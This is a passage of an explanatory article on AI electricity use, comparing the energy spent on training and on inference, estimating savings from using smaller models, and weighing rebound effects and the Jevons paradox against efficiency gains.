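Commercial developers seem to divide their computing in a similar way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The estimates depend on assumed utilisation and rental prices, and MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models.

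These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments often leave chips idle, so they probably account for a smaller share of the FLOPs. Their share of the energy should be closer to their share of spending, since idle chips still draw power. For Olmo 3, development took 82% of the GPU-hours and 81% of the GPU energy.

### Does training or inference use more electricity?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh of that, or 0.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on IEA figures. The share that went to training is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much energy they use for training.

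Our World in Data concludes that inference probably accounts for most of AI's energy use, because training xAI's large model Grok 4 took an estimated 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of AI's total. But that figure covers only one company's final training run. If the run took a tenth of xAI's research computing, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole programme would have used about 3 TWh, or 2% of the total. Training and research would reach 40% of the total only if there were about twenty programmes of that size, and few companies work at that scale.

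Estimates of who uses the world's AI chips support the same conclusion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of operational AI computing at 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. Even if these developers put two thirds of their computing into training and research, that would be at most a third of the world's total. Other companies train models too, but inference probably uses more than half of AI electricity worldwide.

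The balance between training and inference can be different at a single developer. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025, about $4.1 billion of it on training models. The other $5.6 billion covered staff and all other expenses as well as inference, so inference may well have cost less than training.

Training and inference have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers just as it would for users, but the energy counts as training. Generating answers took 87% of the energy used in the last training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. Those stages used 17 times as much energy as the equivalent stages for the version that answers without long reasoning. Anything that reduces the energy needed for inference would therefore also reduce the energy needed for this kind of training.

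Energy per request varies even more. Our World in Data gives 0.24 watt-hours for Google's median Gemini text prompt, about 0.3 for a typical ChatGPT query, and around 50 for a request to an AI agent that reasons through many steps. Training Grok 4 used about as much energy as a trillion queries at 0.3 watt-hours each, which is nearly three years of use at a billion queries a day. At 50 watt-hours each, about 6 billion requests would use the same amount.

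### Halving the training energy of one model

If a model uses energy T in training and I in inference over its lifetime, halving T reduces the lifetime total by

**T / (2 × (T + I))**

OLMo 2 7B used 157 MWh in its final training run. Morrison, Na and colleagues also measured how much energy it needed to answer 2,400 chat prompts on one H100 GPU, with answers of roughly 200 tokens. The GPU used 0.018 kWh when all the prompts arrived at once, 0.049 kWh when they arrived at eight per second, and 0.358 kWh at one per second. The slowest rate took about 20 times as much energy per answer as sending all the prompts at once, because the GPU processed fewer prompts together.

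The table applies these measurements to two hypothetical uses of the model. A research group might need 10 million answers, while a popular service might give 100 million a day for two years, or 73 billion in total.

| Use | Prompts arrive | Inference energy | Lifetime saving from halving training energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | Eight per second | 0.2 MWh | 49.9% |
| Popular service | All at once | 548 MWh | 11% |
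| Popular service | Eight per second | 1,490 MWh | 5% |
| Popular service | One per second | 10,889 MWh | 0.7% |

Almost any saving in training energy lowers the research group's total energy use, but inference matters much more for the popular service. If a smaller model trained for longer took twice the energy to train but half the energy per answer, it would cut the service's lifetime energy use by 36% at eight prompts per second.

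The table leaves out the energy used in development, which would increase training's share. It also leaves out the energy used to keep the model in memory between requests, which would increase inference's share, as would longer answers.

### What if everyone used smaller models?

da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimated what the world would save if people chose smaller existing models for tasks where these do nearly as well. The answer was 27.8% of inference energy, or 31.9 TWh in 2025. Nobody would have to train anything new.

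The team picked an efficient model for each of the most popular tasks on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In speech recognition, for example, the efficient model had 73 million parameters and used 81% less energy than the best model, which had a billion. The team measured the energy use of some models and estimated it for the rest from their size. They assumed that everyone using a model larger than the efficient one would switch to it.

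Savings ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task, and average quality rose by 4%. Quality can rise because many people use old models that are larger and worse than newer ones. If everyone instead moved to the best model available, inference energy would increase by 111%.

The percentage depends heavily on how the team measured use. They counted downloads for most models and website visits for models such as GPT-4. But one download may lead to a single test or a billion answers. Benchmarks also don't show whether people who chose a large model had harder problems than those in the tests.

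The saving in TWh depends on further assumptions. It implies that inference used about 115 TWh in 2025. The team assumed that inference accounts for 60% of AI's energy use, a share from a 2022 article by Patterson and colleagues, which implies a total of about 191 TWh for AI. If that total is replaced with the IEA's figure of 155 TWh, the saving is 26 TWh.

The estimate also assumes that people would ask no more questions when answers became cheaper.

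### The rebound effect

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels part of the expected saving. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises. This is the Jevons paradox, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes Jevons's view that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption.

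Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the cost of a training run is proportional to its energy, and the amount of training people do is proportional to cost^(−ε), then

**total energy ∝ (energy per run)^(1 − ε)**

The table shows how total energy use changes when a new method halves both the energy and the cost of a run. Developers could also train larger models instead of more models, with the same effect on the total.

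| Elasticity | Number of runs | Total energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 50% | No rebound |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 71% | Partial rebound |
| 1 | Twice as many | 100% | The whole saving disappears |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 141% | Jevons paradox |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the saving is 29% instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels about two fifths of it.

Luccioni, Strubell and a co-author applied these ideas to AI in a 2025 paper. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites it for a distinction between two kinds of rebound. In direct rebound, people use an AI system more because it has become more efficient. In indirect rebound, people spend the time or money AI saves them on something else that uses resources. Cheaper training that leads to larger models is direct rebound. The distinction doesn't measure how large either effect is.

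*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, developers would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use. This would require demand for computing to be elastic enough, and the argument relies more on past patterns than on a measured elasticity.

The size of the rebound should also depend on how a method saves energy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) points out that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing compared with hardware. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of a run, slowing the chips' clocks in a way that halved electricity use without changing the training time would make the run only 5% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, developers would do only 8% more training, and total energy use would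 fall by 46%.

A better optimiser or a mixture-of-experts model saves chip time, which is the expensive part of training, so its rebound should be much larger. This is especially true while chips are scarce, and the IEA expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. If a developer has more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, a method that halves the time of one run lets the next one start sooner. The chips stay busy, so the developer gets more training done, which may be valuable, but total electricity use hardly changes.

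### Efficiency and growth through 2026

Training has quickly become more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model of fixed quality needs about 65% less compute each year. The table compares this decline with the growth of training and of the data centres that run it.

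| Quantity | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given performance | Divided by 2.8 | Ho and colleagues |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | Epoch AI |
| Power needed to train a frontier model | 2 times | Ostrovsky |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 times | Epoch AI |
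| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3 times | Epoch AI |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5 times | IEA |

Developers have increased compute fivefold each year on top of the gains from better algorithms, instead of using those gains to train equally good models with less energy. Power grew more slowly than compute because chips became more efficient, number formats became shorter and runs became longer. Because runs became longer, the energy used by a frontier run has probably more than doubled each year. In the largest data centres, computing power per watt rose by about 40% a year, but total power still more than doubled.

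Inference shows a similar pattern. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures applied to the same mix of work, the amount of work would have grown about fifteenfold. The IEA also says that the number of active users only tripled, so much of the remaining growth presumably came from heavier tasks such as video generation and agents. Google reported that its median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy after one year. But *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that Google also said rising energy demand from AI could make it harder to reduce emissions.

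The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. That is nearly twice as much as in 2025. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period.

### Would demand have grown anyway?

These trends show that growth has outpaced efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. By Ostrovsky's figures, ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, and people had reasons to use it other than its falling cost. Developers were also competing to build the most capable model, and investors were willing to pay for more chips.

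The effect of efficiency on total energy use depends on what would have happened without it. Companies might have spent the same money on the same chips and trained worse models, in which case efficiency didn't change electricity use. They might have built even more data centres to reach the same capabilities, in which case it saved energy. Or AI might have remained too expensive for most uses and attracted much less investment, in which case efficiency raised total consumption, as the Jevons paradox predicts. The observed growth is compatible with all three.

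For frontier developers, the last possibility seems more plausible than the idea that efficiency saved much energy. A chatbot that cost ten times as much to train and run would probably not have a billion users. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the efficiency gains, and the same reasoning may not apply to smaller users. A hospital that trains one image classifier a year has no obvious reason to train three because each run became cheaper.

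Demand for a particular kind of task can also level off. The IEA estimates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or under 1% of what data centres use now. Further efficiency gains in text queries could well reduce total energy use, while new and heavier uses continue to push it up.

### What evidence would settle it?

Comparing energy use before and after better methods arrive doesn't isolate their effect when the projects also change in other ways. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 project used roughly five times as much energy as its earlier OLMo project, after adding the same allowance for the rest of the server to the earlier figures. Over that time the institute also moved to a larger model, added training stages and generated far more data, so the two totals cannot show how much energy Olmo 3 would have used with the older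 methods.

Better evidence would come from metering all of a developer's chips, including those used for experiments and inference, before and after it adopted a more efficient method. Comparing the developer with similar ones that hadn't adopted the method would help separate the method's effect from general growth. If the adopter's total electricity use fell relative to theirs, the method would have saved energy overall. If only its energy per run fell, the developer would have used the saved energy elsewhere.

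Researchers could also measure the elasticity directly. Cloud companies sometimes change the price of GPU time for reasons unrelated to training methods, such as opening a new data centre. If customers responded to a 10% price cut by buying clearly less than 10% more GPU-hours, their rebound would be only partial. An increase well above 10% would support the Jevons paradox.

A university could run a smaller version of the test on its own cluster. It would record total GPU energy use for several months, introduce a faster training method for some research groups but not others, and keep recording. It would also need to check whether the freed GPUs were switched off, sat idle or ran other people's jobs.
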